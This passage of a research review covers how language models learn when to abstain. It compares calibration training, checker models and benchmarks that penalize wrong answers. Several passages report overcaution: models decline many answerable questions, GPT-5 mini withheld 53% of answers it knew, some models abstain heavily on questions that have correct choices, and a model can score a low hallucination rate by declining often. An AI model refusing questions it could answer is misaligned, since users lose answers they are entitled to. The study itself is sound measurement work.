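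On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the trained model solved 39.5% and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 36.1% and 0.79 for the same model trained with a correctness-only reward. With a confidence threshold of 0.5 for answering, the new training raised the share of correct decisions (giving a right answer or withholding a wrong one) from 39% to 78%. GPT-5, which stated its confidence without this training, decided correctly 72% of the time, though it solved far more of the problems.

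Wu and colleagues also tested the model on SimpleQA. Some of its ability to rank answers carried over from mathematics, but its confidence remained far too high. AUROC rose from 0.56 in the original model to 0.70, and they concluded that calibration is a "meta-skill" that carries over to other subjects. But the trained model knew only 5.8% of the answers, so declining every question would have been correct 94.2% of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, its decisions were correct 54% of the time, so it gave wrong answers to at least 40% of the questions.

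### Training a separate checker

Terven and colleagues compared training Qwen3-14B when to abstain with training a checker (the selector described in the previous section) to decide which of the unchanged model's answers to show. On TriviaQA, the checker showed more answers than Platt-scaled P(True) did (30.9% against 20.2%), and a smaller share of them was wrong.

At a threshold of 0.65, P(True) and the checker each let through about 40% of the answers, but the checker reduced the error rate from 23.0% to 16.2%. At 0.85, P(True) let through almost nothing, while the checker let through 20.9% of the answers with an error rate of 11.3%. Refitting the old P(True) score with the same 8,000 graded answers changed almost nothing, so the grades alone do not explain the gain. The checker had also learned to distinguish answers that P(True) scored alike.

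For the other approach, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train four versions of the model, with three runs of each. The versions differed in how many responses the algorithm compared at a time, whether each question appeared with one threshold or three, and whether the penalty followed the stated threshold or stayed fixed. None of these changes helped consistently. For example, a penalty that followed the threshold gave a better score than a fixed one in two of the three runs and a worse score in the third.

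Reinforcement learning made the model abstain more often and get a smaller share of its answers wrong. The original model, when told the threshold, answered 79% of the TriviaQA questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. The trained versions answered 28% to 46% of the questions and got 22% to 31% of their answers wrong. But the best version had an average score of 0.009, compared with 0.042 for the checker, and one reinforcement learning run took about two hours, compared with less than 40 minutes for the checker.

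On NQ-Open, the checker answered 9.5% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. Its average score was −0.012, slightly worse than the 0 it would have scored by never answering. Correcting the grades that a reviewer had checked raised the score to −0.004, with a 95% interval from −0.015 to +0.006. The checker may therefore have done as well as never answering, but nothing shows that it was worth using on these questions.

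### Why the training results differ

Wu and colleagues' training succeeded and Terven and colleagues' comparisons were inconclusive, but the two studies differed in several ways. Wu and colleagues used a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Terven and colleagues had a single computer and cut their planned 1,008 training questions to 504 to save time. Their three short runs of each version were too few to detect modest differences.

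Rewarding a model for abstaining also provides less information than rewarding it for stating its confidence accurately. In Terven and colleagues' experiment, a right answer earned 1 point more than a wrong one at every threshold, and the algorithm compared each response with the average of the others in its group. Suppose that all eight responses to a question are answers, four right and four wrong. Each right answer then scores 0.57 above the average of the others, and each wrong one 0.57 below, whatever the threshold. The penalty cancels out, so the model learns about the threshold only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions. When a model states its confidence, every response can show whether that confidence was too high or too low.

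Wu and colleagues' attempt with GRPO may have failed because the method divides by the standard deviation, which He and colleagues blamed for an earlier failure to learn thresholds. But the division can't be the only obstacle, because Terven and colleagues had switched it off and raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 still lowered coverage by only about two points.

Grading differed too, because a program can reliably check the whole-number answers to BeyondAIME problems, while exact matching on trivia rejects many correct answers. If training penalizes correct answers, a model may learn to withhold things it knows. But the checker learned from the same kind of grades and still improved, so poor grading alone doesn't explain the difference either.

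### Unanswerable questions and reasoning

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. The collections contain about 35,000 questions in total, according to *AgentAbstain* (2026). Some questions have no known answer, omit a necessary detail or rest on a false premise, and others ask for opinions or depend on outdated information. Larger models did little better than small ones. Additional training in reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, and abstention worsened even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of that training.

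Rewarding only correct answers could produce this effect, but *AbstentionBench* did not isolate the cause. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain. This agrees with the circuit study, where the margin separated the two kinds of question fairly well (average AUROC 0.81), but the models still answered many they should have declined.

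Later work suggests that greater ability doesn't remove the problem, although targeted training can. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. The model did this as well as or better than much larger models, and models with stronger general reasoning weren't consistently better at it than others.

### Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers

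*AA-Omniscience* (2025) penalizes wrong answers on 6,000 factual questions across 42 topics. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the benchmark, noted that Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't get right.

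Scores have since risen considerably. In an undated later ranking by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first with 33 and GPT-5.5 is third with 20. In another of its rankings, which followed the release of GPT-6 Astra, Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43.

Much of this progress may come from answering more questions correctly rather than from abstaining better. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67%. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its zero point suggests, GPT-5.5 got 37% wrong and declined about 6%, while Fable 5.1 got 24% wrong and declined about 9%. Fable 5.1 would then have declined only about a quarter of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

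A model can get a low hallucination rate just by declining to answer often. In the same ranking, MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declines nearly every question it can't answer and possibly many that it can.

### Declining too often

Unnecessary abstention deserves the same attention as wrong answers, because a test that scored only correct abstentions would give a perfect score to a model that never answers anything. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures both how often a model declines questions that require abstention and how often it declines answerable ones. *AgentAbstain* also pairs the two kinds of error in its tests.

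Measured rates of unnecessary abstention are often high. The ten models in the circuit study declined 32% of answerable questions and answered 30% of unanswerable ones. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 items with a prompt telling them to abstain without sufficient evidence. They declined only 10% of the answerable items, and the prompt stopped them from answering any that they should have declined.

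Declining an answerable question is sensible when the model doesn't know the answer. I-CALM uses forced guesses to distinguish these cases from those where the model could have answered correctly. Under the simple "I don't know" instruction, GPT-5 mini withheld 53% of the answers it would have got right. In the DeepMind study, GPT-4o would probably have answered correctly about 60% of the questions it declined.

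*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers (2026)* tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and allowed them to abstain. When the right answer was among the choices, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra almost never abstained. The Gemini models abstained on about 6% of these questions, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and GPT-6 Astra on 63%. The models may not have known some of the answers, in which case abstaining was justified.

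The researchers then replaced the right answer with another wrong one, so that abstaining became the only correct response. Abstention rose by an average of 5 points, and by no more than 11 for any model. Only two of the eight increases were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. How often a model abstained therefore depended much more on its general caution than on whether a right answer was available.
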